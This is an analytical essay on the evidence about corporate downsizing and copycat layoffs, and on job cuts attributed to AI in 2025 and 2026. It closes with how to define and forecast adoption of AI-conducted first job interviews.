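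Some firms did better after layoffs. *Changes in Corporate Performance Associated with Layoffs* (Iqbal and Akhigbe, 1997) studied 48 firms that laid off at least 5% of their employees between 1985 and 1990, comparing them with their industries. Cash flow and cost efficiency improved significantly, although sales were poor. Firms that disclosed good news along with the layoffs improved, while the rest deteriorated. The sample is small, and a firm with good news to announce may have been about to improve anyway. *A review and synthesis of downsizing research* (House and DeWitt, 2025) covers 329 articles and still describes downsizing as a dilemma.

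There is less evidence on productivity. *Examining the Incidence of Downsizing and Its Effect on Establishment Performance* found that downsizing reduced labour costs per employee but also sales per employee. A firm could therefore save on wages without becoming more profitable.

The cost of making cuts also reduces the savings. McKinley and colleagues cite estimates from the early 1990s that dismissing an employee on $30,000 a year cost about $7,000, and hiring a replacement cost between $5,000 and $50,000. A firm that dismissed 100 such employees would expect to save $3 million a year in wages. If it soon had to replace 40 of them, it would save only $1.8 million. After spending $700,000 on the dismissals and between $200,000 and $2 million on the new hires, it would end the first year with anything from a $900,000 gain to a $900,000 loss.

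### The employees who stayed

These sums leave out any change in how the remaining employees work. Akerlof, Ashraf and colleagues (2022) studied a large sweater factory in Bangladesh that laid off about a quarter of its workers after labour unrest. The productivity of those who stayed fell sharply and remained low. The drop depended on whether they had lost people who were probably their friends. Defect rates suggest that some of them did worse work to punish management.

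Everyone worked in the same factory, so weak orders or general disruption can't easily explain why losing friends made such a difference. But the layoffs followed a conflict between workers and managers, which may have made the reaction stronger than it would be elsewhere.

In other workplaces, employees may have less reason or less opportunity to withhold effort. *The Economic Performance of Survivors After Layoffs* found no effect of layoffs on later productivity in its sample of plants. It suggests this was because seniority rules determined who had to leave and the plants relied heavily on machinery. Seniority rules leave managers little room for favouritism, and a machine that sets the pace limits how much a resentful worker can slow down. If this explanation is right, layoffs should harm productivity more in offices, where output depends more on what employees choose to do.

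How a firm treats the people it dismisses also affects the employees who stay. McKinley and colleagues describe a study in which remaining employees reacted worst when they identified with their dismissed colleagues and thought those colleagues had been poorly compensated. Generous severance pay can therefore protect morale, but it reduces the savings from the cuts.

A firm also loses skills that are useful only there. An experienced buyer may know which suppliers deliver late and whom to call in the warehouse when they do. A replacement with the same qualifications has to learn all this, and orders go wrong in the meantime. McKinley and colleagues cite research that found downsizing often removes people with such skills and interrupts production. Executives can easily overlook this loss when they choose cuts from a list of salaries and job titles, which doesn't show what each person knows.

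After layoffs, employees the firm wanted to keep may resign. Trevor and Nyberg (2008), in *Keeping Your Headcount When All About You Are Losing Theirs*, found that voluntary departures increased after downsizing, and that personnel practices affected the size of the increase. If a company cuts 10% of its staff and another 3% resign, it chose only the first group. Those who resign are likely to include people with good offers elsewhere. Cascio warns in his 2009 guide that buy-outs carry the same risk, because the best employees can take the money and easily find another job. Golembiewski (1999), in *Lessons from Downsizing*, observes that firms sometimes have to start recruiting while they are still cutting because too many of the wrong people have left.

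Firms often cut staff without changing how they work, and Cascio notes that these firms give the same tasks to fewer people. Output per employee can rise for a while, until exhausted employees make more mistakes or leave. A study that stops after a year could therefore record a gain in productivity and miss the later decline.

### The people who lost their jobs

The evidence of harm to dismissed workers is much stronger than the evidence of harm to firms. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1993), in *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers*, used administrative records from Pennsylvania that linked workers' earnings to their employers. They compared people who had spent at least six years with one employer and then left during a mass layoff in the early or mid-1980s with similar workers who had kept their jobs. Several years after the layoff, the displaced workers were still earning an average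 of 25% less than they otherwise would have.

Comparing dismissed workers with those who kept their jobs accounts for the pay rises the dismissed workers would probably have received. Earnings had also started to fall before people lost their jobs, so comparing pay just before and just after a layoff would understate the loss. Even dismissed workers who found work at similar firms earned much less than they would have if they had kept their jobs.

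These losses apply to long-serving workers in a state whose steel industry was shrinking. People with two years' service have less to lose, and people in a booming city can find another job sooner. The study also left out workers who disappeared from Pennsylvania's wage records. Some of them may have moved to better jobs, and others may never have worked again.

*Responsible Restructuring*, by Cascio, reports a US Labor Department survey from a much better job market, covering people who had lost long-held full-time jobs in 1997 and 1998. In early 2000, about 41% of them were working full-time for at least as much pay as before, and 26% were working full-time for less. Another 11% worked part-time, for themselves or unpaid in a family business, and 21% were unemployed or had stopped looking for work. Among those working full-time for less, more than half had lost at least 20% of their pay.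 According to research that Whetten and Cameron cite, more than half of the managers who lost their jobs between 1989 and 1991 took pay cuts of 30% to 50% to get new ones.

Job loss also seems to shorten lives. *Job Displacement and Mortality* (Sullivan and von Wachter, 2009) matched the Pennsylvania earnings records to records of deaths up to 2006. Among men with long service, the death rate in the year after they lost their jobs was 50% to 100% higher than expected. If three in 1,000 such men would normally die in a year, the rate would rise to between 4.5 and six in 1,000. The effect shrank quickly, but the annual risk of death was still 10% to 15% higher twenty years later.

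*Short-term pain for long-term gain?* cites a study by Sullivan and von Wachter for a loss of 1.5 years of life among people laid off at 40. The study's estimate is 1.0 to 1.5 years, and it assumes that the higher risk of death lasts for the rest of a person's life. Firms could be more likely to lay off less healthy workers, but Sullivan and von Wachter found that this did not explain the result. Men who lost more of their earnings also had a larger increase in mortality, which suggests that money was part of the reason. The findings may not apply equally to women, to younger workers or to countries where people keep their health insurance when they lose their jobs.

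### Did copied cuts turn out worse?

The harms described so far come from layoffs of every kind. Stanford News' *Why “Copycat” Layoffs Won’t Help Tech Companies* reports management scholar Jeffrey Pfeffer's view that recent layoffs at technology companies were mostly the result of social contagion. He adds that layoffs can at least double the odds of suicide and don't improve company performance. Even if he is right on each point, researchers would still have to compare copied layoffs with those firms decided on for their own reasons to show that the copied ones do more harm.

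No study seems to have made this comparison using firms' later profits or the fate of their workers. The closest study looked at share prices. Mannheim Business School's *Do Firms Downsize to Please Investors?* (2018) describes research by Brauer and Zimmermann on about 700 downsizings by Fortune 500 companies between 2001 and 2012. Investors reacted worse to large cuts when many other firms in the industry were also cutting. Brauer and Zimmermann suggest that investors penalise firms that seem to be copying others, though they also think that already pessimistic investors give bad news more weight.

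Investors may simply have learned something about the industry. *Competitors' Stock Price Reaction to Mass Layoff Announcements* found that layoff announcements by S&P 500 firms mostly carry news about the whole industry, and that competitors' shares tend to move in the same direction as the announcing firm's. Investors would then be right to mark down every firm in a wave, even if none had copied another. However, FH Wien's *Reactions of the stock market to corporate layoffs* reports that between 1990 and 2006, investors increasingly accepted common downsizing practices and share returns became more favourable on average.

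Firms that downsized after many others had done so lost less of their reputation than early adopters. University of Illinois News Bureau's *Following Wall Street’s lead can taint corporate reputations, study shows* describes a study by Love and Kraatz of Fortune 100 companies between 1985 and 1994. Companies that downsized dropped in *Fortune*'s next ranking of admired companies, even after the researchers allowed for financial performance. The drop shrank as downsizing became common, and it was smaller for firms in financial trouble than for profitable firms that wanted to earn more.

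The German study provides the best hint that imitation might hurt results. Goesaert and colleagues separated firms that downsized because business was poor from firms that downsized to become more efficient, and the second group did particularly badly. Imitators are more likely to be in that group, since a firm with falling sales has its own reason to cut. But the group also includes firms that had carefully worked out where they could save. Firms with falling sales could also recover when demand returned, which would make their cuts look more successful. Investors seem to have expected the opposite, because in the meta-analysis share prices rose slightly after cuts by firms that weren't in decline and fell after cuts by firms that were.

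A direct test would compare firms with similar sales, profits and staffing, some of which shared directors with companies that had recently downsized and some of which did not. If the firms with such ties cut more jobs and then earned lower profits per cut, imitation would be a likely cause. Until someone runs this test, there is evidence that layoffs did harm, but not that imitation did separate harm.

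Dismissed workers may lose about as much whatever the firm's motive. But if the firm would have kept them had its competitors not been cutting jobs, imitation caused all of their loss. Among Japanese firms, imitation at least made job cuts happen sooner.

### How imitation could add to the harm

Downsizing copied from another firm may not suit the firm that copies it. *A contingency perspective on imitation strategies* (2020) models firms in separate groups, such as local markets, where a practice that is good for one group may be bad for another. Firms that copied the best performer were more likely to adopt something unsuitable, so they did worse than firms that mixed practices from several rivals. When every firm faced the same conditions, copying the best performer worked better. Imitation therefore does the most damage among firms that look alike but have different needs.

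For job cuts, the most important difference between firms is probably slack, meaning spare resources. *Reducing slack* suggests that the benefit of downsizing depends on how much slack a firm has. Suppose two companies have 1,000 employees each. Each employee costs $60,000 a year and, with enough work to do, brings in $80,000 before wages. One company has 100 people with nothing useful to do, while the other needs everyone. Both cut 10% of their staff and save $6 million a year. The first cuts its idle workers and loses no income, but the second loses $8 million in income and ends up $2 million worse off. The second company's managers may have copied the first one's 10% cut because it had worked so well there.

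Success stories make this mistake more likely, and Cascio's 2009 guide names General Electric and Procter & Gamble as companies that executives took as models. Firms can also distribute cuts badly among their departments. Golembiewski thinks the most common approach may be to cut every budget by the same proportion, which treats overstaffed and overworked departments alike.

Imitators may also plan in a hurry. To discover for itself that it has too many employees, a firm has to find out where they are, which is much of the planning. A firm that cuts because its competitors have done so can decide how many people to cut before working out which ones. Whetten and Cameron argue that executives under time pressure make decisions about the whole firm without adequately considering the effects on its parts. In a set of studies they cite, how firms carried out downsizing mattered more than which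 strategy they chose.

Golembiewski describes one company that announced cuts at the end of its annual Christmas banquet, apparently to avoid a confrontation. Some employees unplugged the engine heaters in the car park on a very cold night. At another organisation, about 400 employees met in public sessions to reduce the personnel budget by 20%. Some chose early retirement, others a shorter week or educational leave, and managers accepted most of the proposals. These cases show that a firm still has a lot to decide after it has settled on the size of a cut, though two anecdotes can't show that the second method usually works.

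Cutting jobs quickly can be a mistake even when the cut looks successful. Cascio cites the chip maker TSMC as an example of downsizing that worked. In early 2009, after a record fall in revenue, TSMC cut about 3% of its 23,000 employees. Revenue rose by 80% in the next quarter, and the company rehired 700 of the people it had dismissed, about as many as it had cut. With hindsight, it might have done better to rely on the unpaid leave it had also introduced. Nothing suggests that TSMC was copying anyone, but a firm that rushes to keep up with its competitors also risks dismissing people it will soon need. A firm that imitates later could plan better than the pioneers by studying their mistakes.

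The third way is for many firms to cut at once. Agarwal and Kolev (2016), in *Strategic Corporate Layoffs*, found that S&P 500 companies often announce layoffs within days of one another, while private firms of similar size don't. They attribute this largely to chief executives who want to protect their reputation with investors, and so put off layoffs in good times, when a cut would look like poor management, until bad news elsewhere provides an excuse. SMU Cox's *Layoff Announcements Come in Clusters* (2017) reports that an announcement by one of the 20 largest companies tends to set off others, especially in the same industry, and that the firms that follow mainly lay people off during recessions.

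This kind of imitation can harm workers even if it adds no layoffs. Suppose five employers in a town each dismiss 200 people, and the town has 300 suitable vacancies a year. If the employers make their cuts in different years, everyone can find work within a year. If all five cut in the same year, 700 people are still looking for work at the end of that year, and the last of them wait more than three years. Jacobson and colleagues found that workers' earnings losses depended on local labour market conditions, which supports this reasoning.

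Moving layoffs from good years into recessions does workers serious harm, whereas a difference of a few days between announcements hardly matters to someone who will need months to find a job. Kolev claims that firms would spread layoffs more evenly if they worried less about their reputation with investors, not that they make too many. The harm from bad timing falls mostly on the dismissed workers, including those from firms that copied nobody, so comparing imitators' profits with those of other firms would not measure it.

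## Whether job cuts attributed to AI follow the downsizing pattern

A company may attribute job cuts to AI for several reasons. Software may already do the work, or managers may expect it to soon. The company may want to spend the money on AI instead of wages. Or sales may have fallen, and the company blames AI because that sounds better to investors. *Attention Asymmetry in AI Layoff Discourse on X* (2026) calls this last practice "AI washing" and reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has acknowledged that technology executives often use AI as cover for layoffs they would have made anyway.

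A firm has direct evidence for a job cut only if its software already does the work. A manager who cuts jobs because of what AI may do next year is relying on a forecast, and other firms' announcements are an obvious source for it.

### What the counts record

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed employees find new work, tracks the job cuts that American employers announce and the reasons they give. From January to November 2026, employers attributed 142,393 cuts to AI, or 21% of the total, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). In the same months of 2025, they attributed 54,694 cuts to AI, or less than 5%, according to BenefitsPRO (2025).

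AI's share of announced job cuts rose partly because the total fell. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) puts the total at 692,510 for the eleven months, down 41% from 1,170,821 a year earlier. If the total had not fallen, AI's share would have been 12%. Nearly half of the fall in other cuts came from government, which makes that fall weaker evidence that firms simply relabelled ordinary layoffs as AI layoffs.

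A few large announcements can also greatly change the count. According to CME Group, employers attributed 38,579 cuts to AI in May and 20,992 in November. These two months account for 42% of the eleven-month figure, and November's number was more than 16 times October's. CME Group also warns that the count doesn't separate cuts planned for the near future from later ones. Procter & Gamble, for example, said in November that it would reduce its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030.

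More kinds of firms now cite AI as a reason for job cuts. In Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026), Andy Challenger of Challenger, Gray & Christmas points to consumer-goods makers and insurers as well as technology companies. Imitation could explain this spread across industries, but so could software becoming good enough to process insurance claims.

In an early 2026 Gallup survey described by James and Pendell in *U.S. Workers Continue to Report Downsizing*, people who were out of work because of a layoff explained in their own words why they had lost their jobs, and only 1% named AI or automation as the main cause. The sample of more than 23,000 included 660 unemployed people, according to Bloomberg's *Tech Workers Who Rarely Use AI Face Triple the Layoff Risk* (2026), so the 1% represents about seven people at most. Workers may also not know why their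 employer cut their jobs. Many of them mentioned restructuring or cost-cutting, which could have involved AI.

| What the share refers to | Period | Share attributed to AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job cuts announced by US employers | January to November 2025 | under 5% | BenefitsPRO |
| Job cuts announced by US employers | January to November 2026 | 21% | CFi.CN |
| Job cuts announced by US employers | November 2026 | 28% | CFi.CN |
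| Laid-off workers, by main reason | early 2026 | 1% | James and Pendell |

The Spokesman-Review's *Tech workers who don't embrace AI face triple the layoff risk* describes a disconnect between how workers and executives explain layoffs, but the two sets of figures are easier to reconcile than that suggests. Four-fifths of the laid-off workers had lost their jobs within the past year, so mostly in 2025, when employers attributed less than 5% of announced cuts to AI. Announced cuts are also only a small part of all layoffs. James and Pendell cite official figures of 1.9 million layoffs and discharges in March 2026. At that rate there would be about 21 million in eleven months, and the 142,393 cuts attributed to AI would be 0.7% of them. Gallup could therefore have found a figure close to 1% even if every employer had been honest and every worker well informed.

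Companies also seem to mention AI less in documents where a false statement has legal consequences. Orgvue's *Fortune 500 companies struggling to deliver tangible benefits from AI* (2026) analyzed Fortune 500 annual reports and found that AI contributed to less than 10% of restructurings. Orgvue has an interest in this result, because it sells workforce planning software and its press release argues that companies grow by investing in people. The figure also counts restructurings rather than jobs, and a few very large restructurings could account for most of the jobs cut.

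### Cuts made in anticipation

Many executives say they cut jobs because of what they expected AI to do. In December 2025, Thomas Davenport and Laks Srinivasan surveyed 1,006 senior executives in 11 countries. Work Forward's *The Self-Fulfilling AI Layoff Prophecy* quotes their main results. In anticipation of AI, 39% had made small or moderate cuts, 21% had made large ones, and another 29% were hiring fewer people. Only 2% had made large cuts because of AI they had already put to use.

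The headline of the Return on AI Institute's press release, *Thirty Times More Companies Cut Headcount Because They Are Anticipating AI Value* (2026), exaggerates the difference. The figure of thirty is the 60% of firms that made cuts of any size in anticipation of AI divided by the 2% that made large cuts after actually using it. Counting only large cuts in both groups gives a ratio of about ten.

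Some of the 60% may not have cut anything yet, because the report counts "actual or planned headcount reductions", as quoted in Human Resources Director's *Employers warned against workforce cuts based on AI's potential*. Davenport and Srinivasan also founded the institute, which advises companies on getting value from AI. Their survey found that companies that measure this value get the most of it.

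Other surveys found far fewer cuts. In McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts*, 32% of respondents in 2025 expected AI to reduce their organisation's headcount within a year, but only 14% of respondents in 2026 reported that it had. In 2026, 39% expected a reduction in the coming year. If expectations came true at the same rate, about 17% would report one in 2027.

*Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 734 senior finance executives at American firms near the end of 2025 and found that AI had almost no effect on employment before 2026. Executives at firms with 500 or more employees reported that AI had reduced their total employment by an average of 0.01% in 2025, and they expected a 0.70% reduction in 2026. Smaller firms expected a slight increase. Weighted to represent the economy, the answers imply about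 502,000 fewer jobs in 2026, or less than 0.4% of the workforce, with an error range of 262,000 to 741,000. Executives chose from broad categories such as "1 to 5%", so these small averages are rough.

Fortune (2026) was not quite right in reporting that 44% of firms planned AI-related job cuts and that the 502,000 was nine times the previous year's total of 55,000. The 44% is the share of executives who described some role or responsibility that AI would replace, and a firm can give AI a task without dismissing anyone. The 55,000 is Challenger's count of announced cuts, while the 502,000 is a net change in employment, which includes jobs that firms never fill.

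Few firms need to cut jobs to pay for AI. The median large firm in the survey by Baslandze and colleagues expected to spend $300,000 on AI in 2026, which would pay for only a handful of employees. Cutting jobs to fund AI is much more plausible at technology companies that are spending tens of billions. Work Forward suggests that job cuts at these companies also serve as advertising, because a company that sells AI wants to show that its product saves money.

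Chief executives may also be cutting jobs to protect themselves. Work Forward cites a survey by the consulting firm BCG in which half of 604 chief executives believed that keeping their job depended on getting AI right by 2026. Scharfstein and Stein's model predicts herding under these conditions, because an executive who cuts jobs along with everyone else can share the blame if the cuts fail.

Some cuts do seem to follow actual use of AI. S&P Global asked businesses worldwide how their adoption of AI had affected employment over the past year. The share that reported fewer employees was five percentage points higher than the share that reported more. For example, 15% could have reported fewer and 10% more. The gap doesn't show how many jobs were involved.

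### Returns, share prices and morale

Companies that gain the most from AI don't seem more likely to cut jobs than others using it. Gartner (2026), a research and advisory company, surveyed 350 executives in the third quarter of 2025, all at companies with revenue of at least $1 billion that were piloting or using AI agents or other advanced automation. About 80% reported workforce reductions, and the rate was nearly the same whether returns on the technology were high, modest or negative.

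This survey result is weaker evidence than it sounds. If half the executives reported high returns and half reported low ones, the survey could easily have missed a true difference of eight percentage points in how often the two groups cut jobs. The comparison also treats a company that cut 1% of its staff like one that cut 20%, and the returns are the executives' own estimates. In *Fortune*, Angelo (2026) quotes Helen Poitevin of Gartner describing the cuts as "a kind of one-time exercise by many in small amounts". Small cuts would have little effect on a large company's returns whether they were wise or not. The survey does count against the claim that AI pays off mainly through smaller payrolls, because companies with high returns should then have cut jobs more often.

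The survey by Baslandze and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Executives who considered lower labour costs an important reason to invest in AI didn't report significantly larger productivity gains than other executives. Those who considered better products an important reason expected productivity gains in 2026 to be 1.2 percentage points higher than others did.

Executives also think AI has helped more than their own figures imply. Baslandze and colleagues calculated productivity growth by subtracting the change in employment that executives attributed to AI from the change in revenue they attributed to it. This came to 0.6% for 2025 and an expected 1.8% for 2026. Executives' direct estimates of the gain in output per worker for 2025 were already about as high as the calculated figure for 2026. Baslandze and colleagues think the revenue is probably still to come, as in the productivity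 J-curve, but optimism among executives would produce the same gap.

Neither number comes from company accounts, and job cuts alone can raise the calculated one. If a firm dismisses 1% of its staff because of AI and its revenue doesn't change, its calculated productivity rises by about 1%, even if the software does nothing and the remaining employees work unpaid overtime.

Investors have shown little enthusiasm for AI layoffs. Ma (2026), in *90% of executives say AI hasn’t boosted productivity*, describes research with colleagues at the University of Pittsburgh and elsewhere on hundreds of AI investments and layoff announcements by American public companies over five years. The share-price reaction to the layoffs averaged close to zero and was negative or close to zero for more than half of the announcements, though shares in the payments company Block jumped when it announced cuts.

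Ma takes the weak reaction as a sign that the layoffs have hidden costs. Investors may also have already expected the cuts, or they may have welcomed the savings but worried about what the cuts revealed about sales. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) cites another study, in which 56% of companies that announced staff reductions saw their shares fall over the following months. Nobody can tell whether 56% is high without knowing how many similar companies' shares fell in those months.

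Ma stresses that fear is a hidden harm. He and his colleagues analysed millions of employee reviews on Glassdoor. Comments about AI were much more negative than the reviews as a whole, and became sharply more negative after a company announced layoffs due to AI. Firms where employees felt better about AI were more productive. Managers' optimism about AI, measured in about 10,000 earnings-call transcripts, had no significant relationship with productivity.

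The drop in sentiment after layoffs is believable, but some of the angry reviews may come from people who have just lost their jobs rather than from those who stayed. The link between sentiment and productivity is harder to interpret, because a well-run company may train its staff properly, which would make them more productive and happier with AI. To show that fear lowers productivity, researchers would need a study more like the Bangladeshi factory study, which tracked individual workers before and after layoffs.

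Employees who avoid AI after seeing colleagues dismissed may be putting their jobs at risk. In Gallup's data, technology workers who used AI less than once a month had an 18% predicted probability of being laid off, compared with 6% for those who used it more often. But some of the infrequent users may have used AI less because they worked in the kinds of jobs that companies were cutting anyway.

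### Two companies that changed course

In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced it would cut 45 customer-service jobs. The bank said a new AI voice bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union replied that calls were increasing, and that the bank was offering staff overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. The union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal. In August, the bank withdrew the cuts, apologised, and let the 45 employees choose whether to stay. It conceded that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations".

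The bank misjudged how many people it still needed, but it never said that the bot had failed. The bot was already in use when the bank cut the jobs, so using AI doesn't guarantee that a firm will get the number right. The mistake came to light because a union contested the figures within weeks. A firm without a union might have paid for the overtime and never announced the mistake.

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is the better-known case, and people often misreport it. In February 2024 it announced that its AI assistant had handled two-thirds of its customer-service chats in the first month, and equated this with the work of 700 full-time agents. The company had already stopped hiring and was letting its workforce shrink as people left. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that Klarna had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered.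 Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human.

Klarna's figure of 700 agents measured workload, much of which outside contractors had handled. The company did not fire 700 employees and then rehire them. It corrected one part of the change that had gone too far, but it kept the assistant, which it later said did the work of more than 800 agents, and continued to reduce its total staff.

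Reversals may be common. Human Resources Director cites research by Careerminds which found that, among employers that had laid people off because of AI, nearly a third had rehired for between 25% and 50% of the roles they had cut, and 35.6% had rehired for more than half. Careerminds sells services for dismissed employees, so it has an interest in the subject, and employers may count a reopened role as rehiring even if the new job is different or pays less. Rehiring also wouldn't prove that the cuts were a fad, just as it didn't for the downsizing that Baumol and colleagues studied.

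### Were the technology layoffs copied?

In late 2022, when Meta, Amazon and others were dismissing thousands of people, Jeffrey Pfeffer argued in an interview with Stanford News that technology companies were copying each other's layoffs. Most of the cuts that firms attribute to AI came later. Pfeffer granted that Meta had probably hired too many people and that technology shares had been overvalued, but he did not think either explained the layoffs, because these companies were profitable and had plenty of money.

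The usual reply is that the companies had the same problems at the same time. Meta's workforce nearly doubled between the end of 2019 and the autumn of 2022, as people spent more time online during the pandemic. Then demand slowed, and the US Federal Reserve raised its main interest rate from almost zero to over 4% within a year. Higher rates make distant profits less valuable. A project that will earn $1 million in ten years is worth about $905,000 today at an interest rate of 1%, but only about $614,000 at 5%. Technology companies employed many people on such projects, so they had reason to cancel some projects even if they could afford to continue them.

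This reply answers Pfeffer's strongest point, because having enough money to pay unneeded staff isn't a reason to keep them. Apple grew its workforce much more slowly than its competitors during the pandemic, and it avoided mass layoffs in 2022 and early 2023 even though it could see theirs. That fits overhiring better than contagion, though one company can't settle the matter.

Overhiring explains the timing of the cuts less well. A company with too many employees can reduce their number over several years, and profitable companies could have delayed their cuts. They may have waited until cuts elsewhere made their own safer, like Ahmadjian and Robinson's Japanese companies, in which case overhiring and imitation each partly explain the cuts. A proper test would compare companies that had overhired equally but differed in how many of their peers had already announced cuts.

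The same alternative causes affect the cuts attributed to AI. In November 2025 Andy Challenger still said that some industries were correcting after the pandemic hiring boom, according to Bloomberg's *US Companies Announce Most October Job Cuts in Over 20 Years* (2025). Work Forward describes a related dispute about young workers. Economist Erik Brynjolfsson found that AI had reduced jobs for recent graduates in fields such as customer service and computer science by 16%. Google economists Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet objected that half of the losses had appeared by June 2023, about six months after ChatGPT's release. Firms could hardly have rebuilt their operations around AI in that time. They could have stopped hiring in anticipation, but interest rates are a simpler explanation for such early losses.

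### How far the comparison with the 1990s holds

McKinley and colleagues linked the cuts of the 1990s to jobs whose output is hard to measure, such as middle management. AI seems to threaten different jobs. Baslandze and colleagues asked executives which work AI would replace and which it would enhance. The executives named office and administrative jobs for replacement about twice as often as for enhancement, but management jobs only about one-seventh as often. A firm can check fairly easily whether software enters invoices correctly, so it has less need to copy others when deciding which jobs to cut.

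A firm has more need to copy others when it decides how soon to cut jobs, because nobody knows what AI will be able to do in two years, and it can't find out by running a trial. The anticipatory cuts in Davenport and Srinivasan's survey are therefore the most likely to spread by imitation.

Investors have tolerated AI layoffs but generally have not rewarded them, much like their response to layoffs in the 1990s. But the jump in Block's share price may influence executives now, as headlines about the companies whose shares rose after layoffs may have done then.

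Firms kept downsizing in the 1990s after surveys such as Wyatt's had reported disappointing results. Evidence on job cuts attributed to AI has arrived sooner, with Gartner and others reporting on the cuts while they are still spreading. It is about as discouraging as the old surveys and shares their main flaw, which is that it mostly records executives' opinions. It probably won't do much more than the old surveys did to stop firms from cutting jobs.

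AI cuts are easier to reverse in some ways. Many firms are shrinking by hiring less, so they pay no severance and can resume hiring at any time. This hurts people looking for work. *Attention Asymmetry in AI Layoff Discourse on X* cites a 14% fall in the rate at which people aged 22 to 25 find jobs. Layoff counts don't include people who were never hired, so the harm could grow while the counts stay low.

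Most firms also rent their AI. Subscriptions and other running costs make up more than half of AI spending at large firms and about two-thirds at small ones, according to Baslandze and colleagues. In the 1990s, when firms bought computers and software, the extra equipment per worker accounted for roughly half of the productivity gains, compared with about 15% with AI. A firm can cancel a subscription more easily than it can sell a computer system, but dismissed employees are as hard to replace as ever. The few who knew how to do the work without AI may be the hardest to replace.

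Job cuts attributed to AI are still a smaller wave than the earlier downsizing by most measures. McKinsey found that AI had reduced headcount at 14% of organisations, well below the share of firms that downsized each year around 1990, though those firms gave many different reasons and were mostly larger.

### Cuts that are early rather than wrong

The most important difference from the 1990s is how fast the technology is improving. Gartner, Davenport and Srinivasan, and Baslandze and colleagues all surveyed executives in the second half of 2025, and the models available now are far more capable. If a firm cuts a job that software can't yet do, software may be able to do it well two years later.

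Suppose a bank needs 100 people to answer calls, and AI can do the work of a total of 10 of them this year, 20 next year and 30 the year after. The bank dismisses 30 people at once, which leaves it 20 people short in the first year and 10 short in the second. A more cautious bank cuts 10 jobs each year, so both banks have the 70 people they need by the third year. Over the first two years, the hasty bank saves 30 more annual salaries than the cautious one, or $1.8 million at $60,000 each. If each missing person costs it $80,000 a year in lost customers and overtime, it loses $2.4 million and ends up $600,000 worse off than the cautious bank.

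If AI could already take over the work of 30 people in the second year, the hasty bank would be short-staffed for only one year and would end up $400,000 worse off. Faster progress makes a premature cut less costly but also harder to recognise afterwards. Someone who compared the two banks in the third year would find the same number of employees in both and might credit the hasty one with foresight, though a cut that lasts may still have been a mistake when the bank made it.

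Reversals can also mislead forecasters in the opposite direction. If the hasty bank rehires 20 people in the first year, commentators will probably conclude that AI can't answer calls. Two years later the bank may dismiss the same people again, this time correctly, and pay severance twice. A forecaster who treated the first reversal as the end of the practice would predict far too few AI-related job cuts.

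Firms can have reasonable grounds for cutting jobs early. Reorganising work takes time, and a firm that waits until the software is ready will start later than its competitors. Managers may also find it hard to change how people work while everyone still has their old job. But cuts remove people who know where the work goes wrong and, if Ma is right, the cuts also turn the remaining employees against software meant to help them.

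Firms also lose little by waiting in many of the jobs that AI threatens first, because staff turnover is high. If 30% of the bank's 100 call-centre staff leave each year, it can shrink to 70 within a year by not replacing them, and could easily match the pace of the software without dismissing anyone. Announcing layoffs in advance does little to help such a firm benefit from the technology, so the announcement is more likely to be meant for investors or competitors.

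Past forecasts about computers have been right about the direction of change but wrong about the date. Leavitt and Whisler made their prediction about middle managers in 1958, about 25 years before large white-collar cuts. A firm that acted on it in 1960 would have spent decades without managers it needed. AI is advancing much faster than computers did then, so the delay should be shorter, but forecasters disagree even about the direction. Cameron reports in *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt* that economists at Goldman Sachs see no wave of AI layoffs yet and expect AI to displace more workers after 2027. Gartner predicts that autonomous technology will create more jobs than it destroys by 2028 or 2029.

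An announcement is easier to judge later if it names the work that AI will take over. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports that Challenger, Gray & Christmas and the labour-data company Lightcast want employers to name it. If an insurer says that software will process its simple claims by 2028, anyone can check in 2028 whether the software does, and whether the insurer had to hire people to process them before then. Almost any later number of employees will seem consistent with the announcement if the insurer says only that it is reorganising around AI.

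## Putting numbers on adoption, depth of use and abandonment

Nobody can check a forecast unless it specifies what will happen, to whom and by when. AI-led first interviews are a good worked example because they are spreading quickly, applicants can see which employers use them, and the trial in the Philippines gives some evidence of how well they work.

At the end of 2026, a forecaster could ask what share of American private firms with at least 250 employees will use software to conduct first job interviews at the end of 2031. A firm counts as a user if, in the last three months of the year, software conducted the first interview for at least one vacancy, asking questions and reacting to the answers with no employee present. Software that only schedules interviews, transcribes them or records answers to fixed questions doesn't count. Use is deep if software conducts at least half of the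 firm's first interviews. A firm has abandoned the software if it used the software a year earlier but no longer uses it for any vacancy.

Estimates of adoption can depend heavily on the survey. MyPerfectResume's *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut* (2026) reports that 73% of employers use AI in hiring decisions, based on a March 2026 poll of 1,000 American human resources employees. Three months earlier, SHRM, an American association for the profession, surveyed 1,908 human resources professionals, and only 27% reported using AI for recruiting. Hiring can't have changed that much in three months. A forecast that 50% would be "using AI in hiring" would have been too low by the first survey and too high by the second.

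### A starting figure

No survey has asked exactly this question, so the forecaster has to estimate a figure for 2026 from related surveys. In SHRM's survey, 39% of organisations used AI somewhere in human resources, including 60% of the largest and 35% of midsize ones. If the share of these users that apply AI to recruiting is the same at every size, about 42% of the largest organisations and 24% of midsize ones used it for recruiting. HR Tech Feed's *Survey* (2025) describes a poll in which 34% of the companies that used AI in hiring used it for interviews. Multiplying these figures suggests that about 14% of the largest organisations and 8% of midsize ones used AI for interviews at the end of 2025.

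Some of those companies probably used AI only to analyse interviews conducted by people, which would make the estimate too high. But use has grown since then. Human Resources Director's *Employers turn to AI interviews as AI-driven applications surge* (2026) reports a November 2026 poll by the hiring-software company Greenhouse, in which 52% of employers were introducing structured AI interviews. Greenhouse polled 1,347 recruiters and hiring managers in five countries, so a company with many recruiters could be counted more than once. A company that is "introducing" a tool may also not have used it yet.

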